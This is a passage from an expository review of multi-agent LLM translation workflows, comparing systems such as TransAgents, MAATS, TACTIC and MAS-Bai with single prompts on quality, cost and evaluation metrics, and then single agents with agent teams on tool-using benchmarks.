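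The system has fewer agents if we count separate conversation histories instead of job titles. Each stage has three roles but only two histories, because the action agent and the Junior Editor read the same growing conversation, while the Senior Editor judges from a separate, shorter input.

In one passage from a fantasy novel, the Translator uses the glossary's name for the hero, Rhode. The Localization Specialist changes it to Rod, and the Proofreader changes it back. The Proofreader also replaces "Star Moon Group", which both earlier stages had used, with the glossary's "Star Moon Mercenary Corps". Both corrections are useful, but the first only undoes a mistake that the Localization Specialist introduced.

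American readers who saw only the English preferred TransAgents' translations to GPT-4-Turbo's 55.6% of the time on 240 chapters of Chinese web novels. The readers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement, was 0.11), so the preference is weak. Translating the whole test set cost $487 with TransAgents and $42 with GPT-4-Turbo.

### Seven reviewers and one editor

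*MAATS* (Wang, Hu and Ali, 2025) replaces the conversation with evaluators that work in parallel. One call translates a sentence. Seven evaluators then each check the translation for one of the MQM error categories that human annotators use: accuracy, fluency, style, terminology, locale conventions (such as number formats), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. An editor receives all their reports and corrects the most severe errors first. There is no second round, so a sentence takes nine calls.

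The evaluators form an independent topology, with the editor as aggregator. They never see one another's reports, so several can flag the same problem and their advice can conflict. In one test sentence, "We provide links to where you can book the fare", the first Chinese version translated "fare" with a word for the price of a ticket, and four evaluators flagged it. The terminology evaluator said only that "fare" should have been highlighted as a glossary term, but the others explained that a price can't be booked, and the editor changed the word to "flight ticket".

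With this design, MAATS flagged 41,547 problems across all its tests, about four and a half times as many as a single model that reviewed its own draft. But many of the problems MAATS flagged didn't match errors that human annotators had marked. The table shows the figures with GPT-4o.

| Category | Flags from self-review that matched | Flags from MAATS that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 795 of 1,449 (55%) | 1,190 of 2,723 (44%) |
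| Terminology | 22 of 292 (8%) | 67 of 950 (7%) |
| Locale conventions | 0 of 29 (0%) | 34 of 2,715 (1%) |

This is probably because an evaluator asked to look only for locale errors tends to report something, even though most sentences contain none. Wang, Hu and Ali reply that most of the unmatched warnings are minor. Even so, the editor has to ignore about 2,700 false or trivial warnings to benefit from 34 real ones, and each warning it wrongly accepts may spoil a good sentence. A developer could probably drop the locale evaluator for most texts with little loss.

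Three professional translators ranked the English-to-Chinese results. MAATS won 62.1% of its comparisons with the self-reviewing baseline using GPT-4o, but only 48.3% using Claude 3 Haiku and 49.2% using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The extra evaluators therefore clearly helped only one of the three models.

### Three drafts and a threshold

TACTIC varies the first draft. One agent writes a literal translation, a sense-for-sense translation and a free one, and another merges them. An evaluator grades the result for faithfulness, expressiveness and elegance, and a scorer turns the grades into a number s. The program accepts the translation if

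s ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold set beforehand. Otherwise two more agents collect related terms and likely context, and the drafting starts again with this material.

This combines chaining with an evaluator-optimizer loop and a form of routing, since only translations that fail the test get further processing. It all depends on the scorer. If a model scores its own translations too high, bad ones pass at once, and if it scores them too low, the loop wastes calls. The added context is also limited, because Li and colleagues have the model imagine the text before and after the passage. For a contract clause, it would invent a plausible contract without reading the real one.

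In a translation from a Chinese central bank report, the loop ran three times with little effect. Where the reference translation has "locally incorporated" financial institutions, the first and third repairs both have "local legal entity financial institutions". The two repairs differ mainly in small wording changes, such as "as well as" for "and". An outside source of financial terms might have helped more than another round of reflection.

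With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, TACTIC scored 96.19 for translation from English on XCOMET, a relative of COMET, while the same model with five examples in a single prompt scored 94.90. Li and colleagues also added the components step by step in a separate test:

| Version, translating from English | XCOMET | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt without examples | 93.30 | 88.02 |
| Single prompt, then the evaluation loop | 94.35 | 89.43 |
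| Three drafts, then merging | 94.32 | 88.96 |
| Three drafts, merging, then the evaluation loop | 94.42 | 89.16 |
| Full system with terms and context | 94.53 | 89.27 |

The evaluation loop alone provides 1.05 of the total 1.23-point gain on XCOMET, and the three drafts alone provide almost as much. Combining them adds hardly anything to either one alone. On COMETKiwi, which uses no reference translation, the full system scores slightly below the single prompt with a loop. Li and colleagues conclude that each agent contributes meaningfully, in line with theories of how human translators think. The figures better fit the simpler explanation that some revision helps and the kind of revision matters much less. The study used only automatic scores, which may miss differences that a human reader would notice.

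### A chain for court judgments

Hong Kong's law operates in Chinese and English, but most of the judgments that make up its case law exist only in English, and the Judiciary has called translating all of them "unnecessary, unrealistic and not cost-effective". Sin and colleagues built a three-step chain to translate these judgments. The translator works paragraph by paragraph, the annotator marks errors from a list of 30 types, and the proofreader corrects them.

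The translator and the proofreader can also receive the five examples from earlier work that are most similar to the current paragraph. Sin and colleagues tested different combinations on one criminal judgment of 200 paragraphs. XCOMET and UniTE, both automatic scores, range from 0 to 1 in this test.

| Version | XCOMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|
| Translator alone, no examples | 0.2192 | 0.6172 |
| Translator alone, five examples | 0.8381 | 0.8745 |
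| Translator and proofreader, both with examples | 0.8486 | 0.8749 |
| All three roles, with examples | 0.8669 | 0.8732 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the examples, which a single prompt can include. Adding the two further roles raises one score by 0.029 and lowers the other by 0.001. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores so low as a translator without examples that the set-up may be faulty, so the later gains over that score are weak evidence about teamwork.

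Sin and colleagues also replaced the annotator with a human expert. In this comparison the proofreader, which was given no examples, scored 0.8290 on XCOMET with the expert's annotations, 0.8435 with the model's and 0.8330 with none. Either the proofreader couldn't make good use of the expert's remarks, or XCOMET didn't capture the improvements. One judgment is too little to decide between these explanations, but the result is a reason not to assume that better criticism leads to a better final text.

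### Choosing a path for each text

A fixed chain processes simple and difficult sentences the same way. Some newer systems use the routing pattern, in which they first inspect the text and then choose between a path with less processing and one with more.

*SAMAS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) routes literary texts by rhythm. It turns a passage into a series of word lengths and computes 81 numbers from them using a wavelet transform, a method for separating fast and slow variation in a signal. The routing rule uses only a few of these numbers. If the entropy, a measure of irregularity, is above 0.85 and slow variation accounts for more than 60% of the signal's energy, the program treats the passage as similar to Faulkner and analyses its sentence structure and metaphors before translating it. It treats all other passages as similar to Hemingway, translates them, and then checks rhythm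 and consistency.

The researchers set the thresholds using 200 passages by those two authors, so it is unclear whether the thresholds suit other writers. Word length is also an awkward measure for Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

The published scores for SAMAS are unreliable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give MAATS the same eight scores, to two decimal places, that Li and colleagues had published for a single prompt to the small model Qwen2.5-14B. Their scores for TransAgents also match those for a single prompt to Qwen2.5-32B. One of SAMAS's fixed paths, supposedly running on a much larger model, has the same eight scores as TACTIC running on Qwen2.5-14B. Whatever the reason for these matches, the table is not evidence that routing by rhythm works.

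MAS-Bai provides much better evidence for routing. It translates Bai, a language of south-western China, from a traditional script that borrows Chinese characters for their sound. A character may therefore look like a familiar Chinese word and mean something unrelated. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Bai*, count two warning signs in each sentence x: ambiguous borrowed characters, a(x), and markers of a word order that differs from Chinese, s(x). The sentence takes the deep path if

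a(x) + s(x) > 2

On the light path, the system retrieves similar sentences with their translations, then translates the Bai sentence into Chinese. The deep path adds an "etymologist", which explains the borrowed characters with examples from a collection of translated sentences, and a "syntactician", which rearranges the sentence. On either path, a second model translates the Chinese back into Bai. If the result differs too much from the original, the system re-runs the step that probably failed, up to three times.

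To isolate the effect of routing, Zheng and colleagues kept the models, prompts and specialists the same and changed only the rule for choosing a path.

| Rule | BLEU | COMET | Average tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the deep path | 14.51 | 58.23 | 1,250 |
| Random choice | 14.85 | 59.10 | 1,012 |
| Count of warning signs | 16.23 | 62.15 | 775 |
| Best path, chosen afterwards by COMET | 16.65 | 62.80 | Not reported |

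Choosing between the two paths at random was slightly better than always using every specialist, which suggests that the extra analysis makes translations of easy sentences worse. The counting rule achieved most of the improvement possible with a perfect choice. It also used fewer tokens than random choice, perhaps because well-matched sentences needed fewer repairs.

The specialists also matter. BLEU fell from 16.23 to 11.45 without the etymologist and to 12.87 without the back-translation check, both below the 13.45 of a single model fine-tuned on the same collection. The design is closely fitted to one script, so a company translating contracts into Spanish would have to find its own warning signs, such as defined terms or the word "shall".

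SAMAS and MAS-Bai adapt to their input, but programmers wrote the rules and the possible paths, so no model freely chooses the next step. In MAS-Bai, a prompted model called the Meta-Agent applies the counting rule, but ordinary code could do the same job with less computation.

### Job titles and what they change

The names of the roles suggest more variety than the systems have. The table classifies the six by their actual arrangement.

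| System | Patterns | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|
| TransAgents | A chain of three stages, each with a critic | The round limit, then a final review |
| MAATS | A chain with parallel reviewers in the middle | The sequence ends |
| TACTIC | A chain inside an evaluator-optimizer loop | The score reaches the threshold |
| Hong Kong judgments | A chain | The sequence ends |
| SAMAS | Routing to one of two chains | The sequence ends |
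| MAS-Bai | Routing, then an evaluator-optimizer loop | The back-translation is close enough, or three repairs have failed |

None of them is an orchestrator-workers system in Anthropic's sense. The chief executive in TransAgents has a title that suggests an orchestrator, but it only selects profiles for predefined jobs. The code specifies those jobs and their order.

A role can change the instructions a call receives, the information it reads, and its power over what happens next. MAS-Bai's etymologist has different instructions from the translator and searches an index of characters that the translator doesn't consult, so calling it "step 2" would change nothing important. By contrast, under the two-round limit, the Senior Editor's judgment within a TransAgents stage has no effect on what happens next, despite the role's title.

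An experiment by Wu and colleagues offers some evidence for team roles. They kept the TransAgents workflow and varied only the agents' profiles. GPT-4 compared the resulting translations with the human reference and with GPT-4-Turbo's translation. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred TransAgents.

| Profile | Preferred to the human reference | Preferred to GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 40.1% |
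| Job title only | 59.6% | 48.2% |
| Title and languages | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| Full biography | 66.2% | 55.9% |

Role descriptions clearly affected the text, since without them the same chain of stages lost to a single model more often than it won. This is evidence that the prompts matter, but it doesn't show that the roles have to belong to separate agents. Showing that would require a comparison with a single call that begins with the Senior Editor's biography, which is missing. The results also depend on a GPT-4 judge, which might favor the more varied vocabulary that came with richer profiles more than human readers do.

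The comparison with a human company only partly explains the design. A publisher divides work among people because they have different skills and limited time. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, but they are separated because a reviewer with its own history reads the draft afresh, parallel calls save time, and a short prompt is easier to follow. Wu and colleagues, for instance, withheld the discussion from the Senior Editor because models at the time handled long texts badly. Larger context windows have weakened that reason, but the benefit of a fresh reading doesn't depend on length.

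The comparison is more accurate when the roles run on different models or include a person. Users of the Hong Kong platform can choose a separate model for each role, and Sin and colleagues treat the agents' output as a draft for human translators, who correct it and make the final decisions. The platform stores their corrections and can use them as examples for later paragraphs.

Job titles can mislead a buyer here, because a supplier may truthfully say that a translator, a legal reviewer and a proofreader worked on the supply contract when all three were prompts to one model. The buyer should ask what each one could read, whether it could stop delivery of a bad translation, and whether any of them was a person.

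## Agentic translation compared with a single prompt

A team of translation agents makes more model calls than a single prompt does, so the company with the supply contract needs evidence that the extra calls improve the Spanish translation. Many published tests can't show this because they run the team and the systems it is compared with on different models. Tests that use the same model for both suggest that a second attempt usually improves a translation, while separate roles and preparatory research add little.

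### Teams against translation engines

The four-role legal pilot by Briva-Iglesias used a 2,547-word English contract. It compared teams that differed in model and in temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, with two conventional translation engines, DeepL and Google Translate. One professional translator with over ten years' experience rated the Spanish versions of the contract's 100 segments from 1 to 4 and ranked the versions of each segment, with ties allowed.

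| System | Fluency | Adequacy | Segments ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 team, temperature 1.3 | 3.52 | 3.68 | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1 team, reviewers at 0.5 | 3.48 | 3.69 | 57 |
| Google Translate | In between | In between | 56 |
| DeepL | In between | In between | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini team, temperature 1.3 | 3.31 | 3.47 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini team, reviewers at 0.5 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 37 |

The same four roles produced both the best and the worst translations, so a team of agents doesn't guarantee better translations than an ordinary engine. The pilot also never ran DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, alone, and a single prompt to it might have beaten DeepL too.

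The paper still concludes that teams translate better than "traditional NMT systems and/or single-agent systems" (NMT is neural machine translation). The conclusion includes single agents only because the paper defines them broadly enough to cover engines like DeepL. Iguenfer and Chtouki repeat the conclusion without mentioning that definition, so a reader would naturally think that four prompts translate better than one.

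The pilot's examples don't show what the team contributed either. The engines mishandled "USD 1,000,000" and translated "Agreement" inconsistently within the contract, while every team wrote "1.000.000 USD" and translated "Agreement" consistently. A single call that reads the whole contract could plausibly do both. The paper also links higher reviewer temperatures to better scores, but the differences are at most 0.08 points and come from one rater. The DeepSeek team's adequacy score was lower at the higher temperature.

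### One model with one call or several

Briva-Iglesias and Dogru (2025), in *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*, ran the comparison that the pilot lacked. They had GPT-4o translate a 537-word contract and a 116-word news text into Spanish, Catalan and Turkish in three ways: with a single prompt; with translator, reviewer and editor agents working in a fixed sequence; and with a team of agents that could revise the translation up to three times. They also tested Google Translate and a single prompt to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Professional translators rated fluency and adequacy from 1 to 4, and each cell below gives the two scores in that order.

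| System | Spanish | Catalan | Turkish | Tokens (Spanish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 3.67, 3.81 | 3.33, 3.56 | 3.56, 3.64 | 1,930 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 3.64, 3.83 | 3.39, 3.67 | 3.64, 3.50 | 2,091 |
| GPT-4o, sequential team | 3.56, 3.78 | 3.44, 3.75 | 3.58, 3.64 | 10,607 |
| GPT-4o, iterative team | 3.72, 3.86 | 3.61, 3.72 | 3.44, 3.56 | 29,325 |
| o1-preview, one prompt | 3.64, 3.92 | 3.69, 3.94 | 3.69, 3.86 | Not available |

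A single call to o1-preview scored highest in five of the six comparisons. The iterative team beat the single GPT-4o prompt in five, and the sequential team beat it in three.

Most of the teams' leads are tiny. Every average in the table is a multiple of 1/36, so each one probably comes from 36 ratings. If so, the iterative team's lead over the single prompt in Spanish adequacy, 3.86 against 3.83, is one extra point on one rating. Over what would be 216 ratings in all, the iterative team scored nine points more than the single prompt, an average of 0.04 per rating. The sequential team scored three points more than the single prompt, and the single call to o1-preview scored 39 more.

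Briva-Iglesias and Dogru acknowledge that their iterative team had technical limitations and might do much better if it were built well. In Turkish, it strayed from the source and mistranslated more sentences. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the single prompts went through the ChatGPT website, which may add its own instructions, while the teams ran in separate software.

Briva-Iglesias and Dogru report that the sequential team used five to six times as many tokens as the single prompt, and the iterative team 14 to 19 times as many. They describe the teams' token use as "multiple orders of magnitude" above the baseline, but even the iterative team's use was only a little over one order of magnitude higher.

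At April 2025 prices, translating the Spanish texts cost 1.4 cents with one prompt, 5.2 cents with the sequential team and 18.9 cents with the iterative team. If costs grew in proportion to length, translating a 30,000-word contract would cost about $0.65, $2.40 and $8.70. Almost any company would pay eight dollars more for a safer contract, so for important documents the small gain in quality is a stronger objection to using agents than the price. The price matters much more to a shop that translates millions of product descriptions.

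The paper infers that o1-preview used far fewer tokens than the teams but gives no count. Even with fewer tokens, o1-preview may not have been cheaper, because OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for it, six times the rate for GPT-4o. At that price, o1-preview would cost as much as the iterative team once it produced about 2,900 output tokens. The Spanish translation itself takes about 1,200, which leaves 1,700 for reasoning. A reasoning model can easily use more than that on two texts, so o1-preview, the best system in the test, may also have been the most expensive.

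### A small model in three stages

A team of agents might also be worthwhile if it lets a cheap model match an expensive one. Kim (2025), in *Multi-agentMT*, tried this at WMT25, an annual machine-translation conference that runs competitions. GPT-4o-mini translated each text, marked errors and proposed corrections, then proofread the result by writing five alternatives and choosing one.

Kim estimates that the three stages cost $48.03 for the whole test set, compared with $100.84 for one pass with GPT-4o and $81.53 with GPT-4.1. Kim describes the quality as comparable. The dollar figures are rough because they assume that only 8% of the tokens were input, which seems implausibly low for a stage whose input includes instructions, examples, the source and a draft.

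The claim about quality has even less support. WMT25's human raters did not assess this system, and in the automatic ranking it beat GPT-4.1 in only one of 31 language pairs. Most of the saving therefore comes from accepting a worse translation. The revision stages made using GPT-4o-mini eight times as expensive as a single pass, which would have cost $6.05.

In a separate experiment, Kim started from drafts by Gemini 1.5 Flash and measured COMET after each stage on 960 segments per language.

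| Stage | English to Icelandic | English to Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 78.75 | 82.49 |
| After error correction | 76.90 | 79.31 |
| After proofreading | 79.22 | 81.42 |
| Proofreading without the correction stage | 75.12 | 78.86 |

The final Serbian text scored 1.07 COMET points below the first draft. Kim writes that COMET scores improved in both languages, but for Serbian this is true only of the step from correction to proofreading. Proofreading mostly recovered points lost during correction, and when used on its own it lowered scores even more. Only one of the four finished versions scored above its draft, by 0.47 points.

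The proofreader also left out parts of long passages, including about half the content in one example. Kim partly worked around this by splitting segments into paragraphs. In a contract, losing a clause would be far worse than keeping an awkward phrase.

A companion study, *A Preliminary Study of AI Agent Model in Machine Translation* (Kim, 2025), found a more favourable result for a team of agents that revises a draft from its own model. The three stages raised the COMET score for English to Spanish from 94.38 to 96.05 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the draft, but lowered it when the draft came from DeepL or MarianMT, an open-source system from 2018. However, DeepL's drafts scored only 65.72, while MarianMT's scored 89.66. A gap that large in favour of the older system suggests that something went wrong in the set-up.

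### Asking the model to translate again

These results don't show whether an improvement comes from the roles or from another attempt. *Please Translate Again* (Wu, Aycock and Monz, 2025) separated the two by comparing a staged method with a plain conversation. The staged method, published by Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues in 2024, has a model research difficult expressions, draft, refine and proofread. In the conversation, the model translates, and then the user asks it three times to translate the text again and make it better.

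Both methods take four calls. Wu and colleagues tested them with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on translation from English into eight languages. The table shows average COMET scores for 221 short documents.

| Calls so far | GPT-4o-mini, staged | GPT-4o-mini, "again" | Gemini, staged | Gemini, "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research notes only | 81.67 | Research notes only | 83.35 |
| 2 | 81.86 | 83.76 | 83.56 | 84.89 |
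| 3 | 83.33 | 84.14 | 84.78 | 84.70 |
| 4 | 83.52 | 84.19 | 84.93 | 84.67 |

The research notes raised the score of the first draft by only 0.2 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Asking for a new version raised it by 2.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.5 for Gemini, and further requests changed little. If only two calls are available, the second is better used for a new version than for research notes.

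The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that asking again beats the staged method. This is true for GPT-4o-mini, but with Gemini the staged method scored slightly higher on these documents on all four of the study's automatic metrics. However, its lead over the second version from the plain conversation was only 0.04 COMET points, and it needed twice as many calls.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models used their research notes. They had GPT-4o list the differences between translations made with and without notes, and trace each difference back to the notes where possible. The notes clearly influenced the wording, but about as often in translations that got worse as in those that got better. A mistaken note about "indemnify", for example, would probably carry over into the draft.

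Repeated requests can also lower a translation's score. On single segments, Gemini's COMET score fell from 84.44 to 83.46 over four versions. Its score on another metric, MetricX, improved over the same versions, so it is unclear whether the translations got worse or only moved away from what COMET scores highly.

### Why a second attempt helps

*Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for part of these gains, which people often credit to reflection. A model writes from left to right, so it translates the beginning of a text before it has written the rest. On a second pass, it can draw on its whole first draft, which is now in the prompt.

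To test this, they cut documents into overlapping pairs of sentences, so that each sentence they scored appeared once as the first in a pair and once as the second. If position didn't matter, the sentences should score equally well in both places. In the first version, they scored clearly lower when they came first, where the model had no earlier translation to draw on. In the second version, the difference almost disappeared. Any second call that includes the draft would get this benefit, including one in a translator-and-reviewer workflow.

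Unlike *Please Translate Again*, the study also had people compare the translations. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, annotators preferred the second version to the first for accuracy, fluency and style, on average across five languages.

Results were more mixed in long runs. The researchers produced 30 versions of each text in sequence and another 30 independently, then used an automatic metric to pick the best of each set. Annotators found the sequential pick more fluent and better in style but less accurate than the independent one, a drawback for a text like a contract, where accuracy matters more than style. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text loses influence as the conversation grows.

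A shorter history helps. The table shows COMET scores for the version that the metric picked out of 30.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, for comparison | 81.33 | 82.22 |
| Second version, without selection | 82.11 | 82.86 |
| 30 independent translations | 83.47 | 83.81 |
| 30 in sequence, full history | 83.28 | 83.96 |
| 30 in sequence, first and latest versions only | 83.72 | 84.23 |

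Dropping most of the old versions from the prompt improved the translations and used fewer input tokens. Including every earlier attempt therefore doesn't necessarily help a model refine a translation.

### Why automatic scores and human ratings disagree

In Briva-Iglesias and Dogru's comparison of five systems, the iterative team's Spanish translations had the lowest COMET score, 82.0 compared with 85.2 for Google Translate. But professional translators gave the team the best score for fluency and the second best for adequacy.

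A higher BLEU score may not mean a better translation. When Iguenfer and Chtouki added self-criticism and a rewrite to their English–Arabic prompt, BLEU rose from 17.73 to 22.83 on 38 texts, while COMET fell slightly from 0.8649 to 0.8629. They regard the higher BLEU score as a sign of better word choice. But earlier in the same paper, they dismissed a BLEU score of 18.84 as misleadingly low because two annotators had given those translations an average of 4.53 out of 5. Since BLEU didn't match human judgment there, its increase after the rewrite is weak evidence that the Arabic improved.

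The wording of the rewriting prompt might explain part of the rise, because it asks for a style suited to Arabic Wikipedia, the source of the reference translations. The rewritten texts could match the references more closely without being more accurate. Nobody rated them, so the study doesn't show whether accuracy improved.

COMET and similar metrics have a different weakness: they are poor at ranking translations that are all fairly good. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took about 200 texts in each of two language pairs, each with eight translations that human experts had scored. They measured how well automatic rankings matched the experts' with Kendall's τ:

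τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement with the experts, and random guessing gives about 0. The best metric reached 0.052 for English to Chinese and 0.086 for English to Russian. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.052 means that the metric agrees with the experts on about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Language models that compared two translations at a time did much better, with τ up to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian.

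COMET can still help compare systems, because random errors partly cancel when researchers average over hundreds of texts. A consistent two-point gain across that many texts probably reflects a real difference, but a half-point gain on two short texts isn't good evidence of one.

A workflow that uses a metric to choose among its drafts can also gain an unfair advantage, because it will score well on that metric, and probably on related ones, even where people see no improvement. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour such systems and says that the human ranking will replace it.

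### Whether models favour their own translations

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work from other sources. In a refinement loop, it could lead a reviewer to approve drafts that need correction. Iguenfer and Chtouki's model gave its own translations an average of 4.82 out of 5 for adequacy, fluency and style alike, compared with the annotators' 4.53. But the annotators rated different texts, so the gap may not be due to bias.

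Even on the same texts, a high score for its own work might only mean that the model is generous to everyone. A better measure subtracts that general generosity:

self-preference = (model − human, own translations) − (model − human, others' translations)

If a model scores its own translations 0.3 higher than a human does, and other systems' translations 0.2 higher, its self-preference is 0.1 and the remaining 0.2 is leniency.

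In Kim's preliminary study, the reviewing prompt returned no errors for 3,872 of 6,992 Spanish translations (55%). The full set contained 23 versions of each source text, so leniency or good translations would explain the result better than self-preference.

Kim responded by removing the option to report no error, which forced the reviewer to suggest at least one change. The reviewer then often paraphrased sentences that needed no correction. Kim argues that any translation can be improved, but COMET scores fell after this stage in both Icelandic and Serbian. For a sentence like "El Proveedor indemnizará al Cliente", a reviewer has no useful change to suggest but must still suggest one.

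Asking a model to translate again has a milder form of the same problem. In *Ladders in Chaos*, the second version almost always differed from the first, though some first versions were presumably fine. A company could limit the risk by telling the model to leave correct sentences unchanged, or by having a lawyer compare the two versions.

Self-preference could also affect a newer system, the University of Amsterdam's entry for WMT26, because Gemini 3.5 Flash judges its own drafts against those of GPT-5.4. Each model writes eight successive drafts. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares the drafts in pairs, picks a winner from each model and chooses between the two winners. It sees each pair in both orders, because the order often affects which translation a model prefers. In tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 10–14% of pairs, compared with about half for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

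However, swapping the order of the drafts doesn't remove any preference the judge has for its own style, and in the final it compares a Gemini draft with a GPT draft. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the judge chose its own draft. They could test for this preference by rerunning the final with GPT-5.4 as judge and seeing whether the winners change.

This entry needs 16 calls to translate each text and 142 to judge the drafts. In the test with eight translations per text, the judge picked the experts' favourite 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Wu and colleagues tested the drafting method with GPT-4o-mini and tested the judge on other systems' translations, so neither test shows how much the 158 calls improve on a single call to GPT-5.4.

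### What a fair comparison needs

A competition can't easily show whether a team of agents translates better than a single prompt. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists eight entries with "agent" or "agentic" in their titles, five for general translation and three for terminology. WMT (2026) has people evaluate the general systems, which is an advantage over automatic scores. But the entries also differ in their models, training and prompts, so a high rank for a team of agents wouldn't show that it did well because the agents worked together. A controlled test has to give the single prompt the same model, instructions and examples as the team.

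A fair comparison should also give both sides the same token budget. For the Spanish texts, the iterative team used enough tokens for 14 single prompts. A fairer baseline would use those tokens to generate several translations and choose among them, to ask again, or to reason for longer. *Ladders in Chaos* comes closest, since it compares sequential and independent drafts over the same number of rounds, but the token counts still differ because the model has to read earlier drafts before writing each new sequential one.

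Small differences also need many ratings. Suppose the difference between two systems' scores for a segment has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. To distinguish an average lead of 0.04 from zero at the usual 95% level, a study needs at least

(1.96 × 0.6 / 0.04)² ≈ 864 segments

Several raters should score each segment, because one translator may dislike a system's style. A four-point scale is also too coarse, because when most segments already get the top mark, a better translation can score only slightly higher. Marking individual errors would give a buyer much more information.

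Longer documents might favour either an agentic workflow or a single prompt. A single call may omit sentences or translate terms inconsistently over sixty pages, and a reviewer could catch those errors. But a reviewer can also drop text, as Kim's proofreader did. *Please Translate Again* limited its documents to 150 words, and the longest text in Briva-Iglesias and Dogru's comparison had 537. The pilot's contract was almost five times as long, but the pilot had no single-prompt baseline.

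Briva-Iglesias describes teams that check terms in legal databases, but none of these experiments tested one. Access to approved terms is one of the better reasons to use an agent for contracts. The organisers of WMT26's terminology task subtitled their findings "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". If that holds for contracts, a model that chooses what to look up could help more than another reviewer. To test this fairly, researchers would also have to run a single prompt that already contains the relevant termbase entries.

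## One agent compared with several on other tasks

The translation teams in the previous section mostly had no tools, so their models could only revise one another's text. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams on tasks that need tools, such as searching websites, analysing company accounts and repairing software. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on one benchmark and up to 70.0% worse on another.

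### What makes a task agentic

Kim and colleagues call a task agentic if it meets three conditions, which they adapt from a checklist by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues:

- the system has to interact with an outside environment over many steps;
- it can't see everything it needs at the start and has to gather information as it works;
- it has to change its strategy in response to what it finds.

They also give a formal test. A task is agentic if

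(R_interactive − R_single) / R_interactive > δ

where R_interactive is the average score of the best system that acts step by step, R_single is the score of the best system that answers in one pass, and δ is a threshold that depends on the task. Suppose an agent that can search a termbase translates 90% of contract clauses acceptably, and a single prompt manages 60%. The ratio is then 0.33. If someone puts the approved terms into the prompt and the single prompt reaches 88%, the ratio falls to 0.02. The same translation job can therefore be agentic or not, depending on what the prompt contains. Kim and colleagues accept that the label also changes as models improve, since a task that needs interaction today may later need only one pass.

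They introduced these criteria because much of the earlier evidence for teams came from tests that didn't involve interacting with an environment. For example, five agents reached 89% on HumanEval, where a vote among separate attempts can correct a wrong answer. When agents act on an environment, an early mistake changes the conditions for later steps, and a vote at the end may come too late to correct it.

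### Gains and losses on six benchmarks

The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and an arrangement of agents. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five arrangements are a single agent and the four topologies described earlier, which usually have three workers. All five arrangements used the same tools and prompts.

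| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office jobs such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.7% | Independent, −11% |
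| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.0% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent. On Finance Agent, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, and on PlanCraft it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. The figures for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are averages of the published rates for nine models, which attempted only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

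Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how far the work can be divided. For a financial question, one agent can study revenue, another costs and a third competitors, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. In PlanCraft, each action uses up materials and so changes what the next action can do. Agents planning at the same time may all plan to use the same block of stone.

This explanation is more convincing than the accompanying complexity score. The researchers score each benchmark from 0 to 1 and predict that teams will do worse than a single agent above about 0.40. But the score is partly based on how badly teams did on that benchmark, so it can't independently predict their results. Finance Agent, where teams gained most, also scores 0.407, slightly above the threshold and almost the same as PlanCraft's 0.419.

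The computing budgets may have been less equal than intended. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement, and say they also matched the total number of steps. But the settings they list allow a single agent ten steps, a decentralized team 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the workers in a centralized team 3 × 3 × 5 = 45. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralized teams 27.7. Extra turns give agents more chances to look things up, which may explain part of the gain on Finance Agent. The teams' loss on PlanCraft is more striking because they had higher limits.

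### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also find that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is that a strong single agent leaves fewer failures to fix, while a team still has to coordinate.

The results for software repair and command-line jobs seem to fit this well. The table counts the 18 model-benchmark pairs for which the researchers published separate rates.

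| Single agent's success rate | Pairs | Best of the four teams did better | Average of the four teams was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 9 | 6 |
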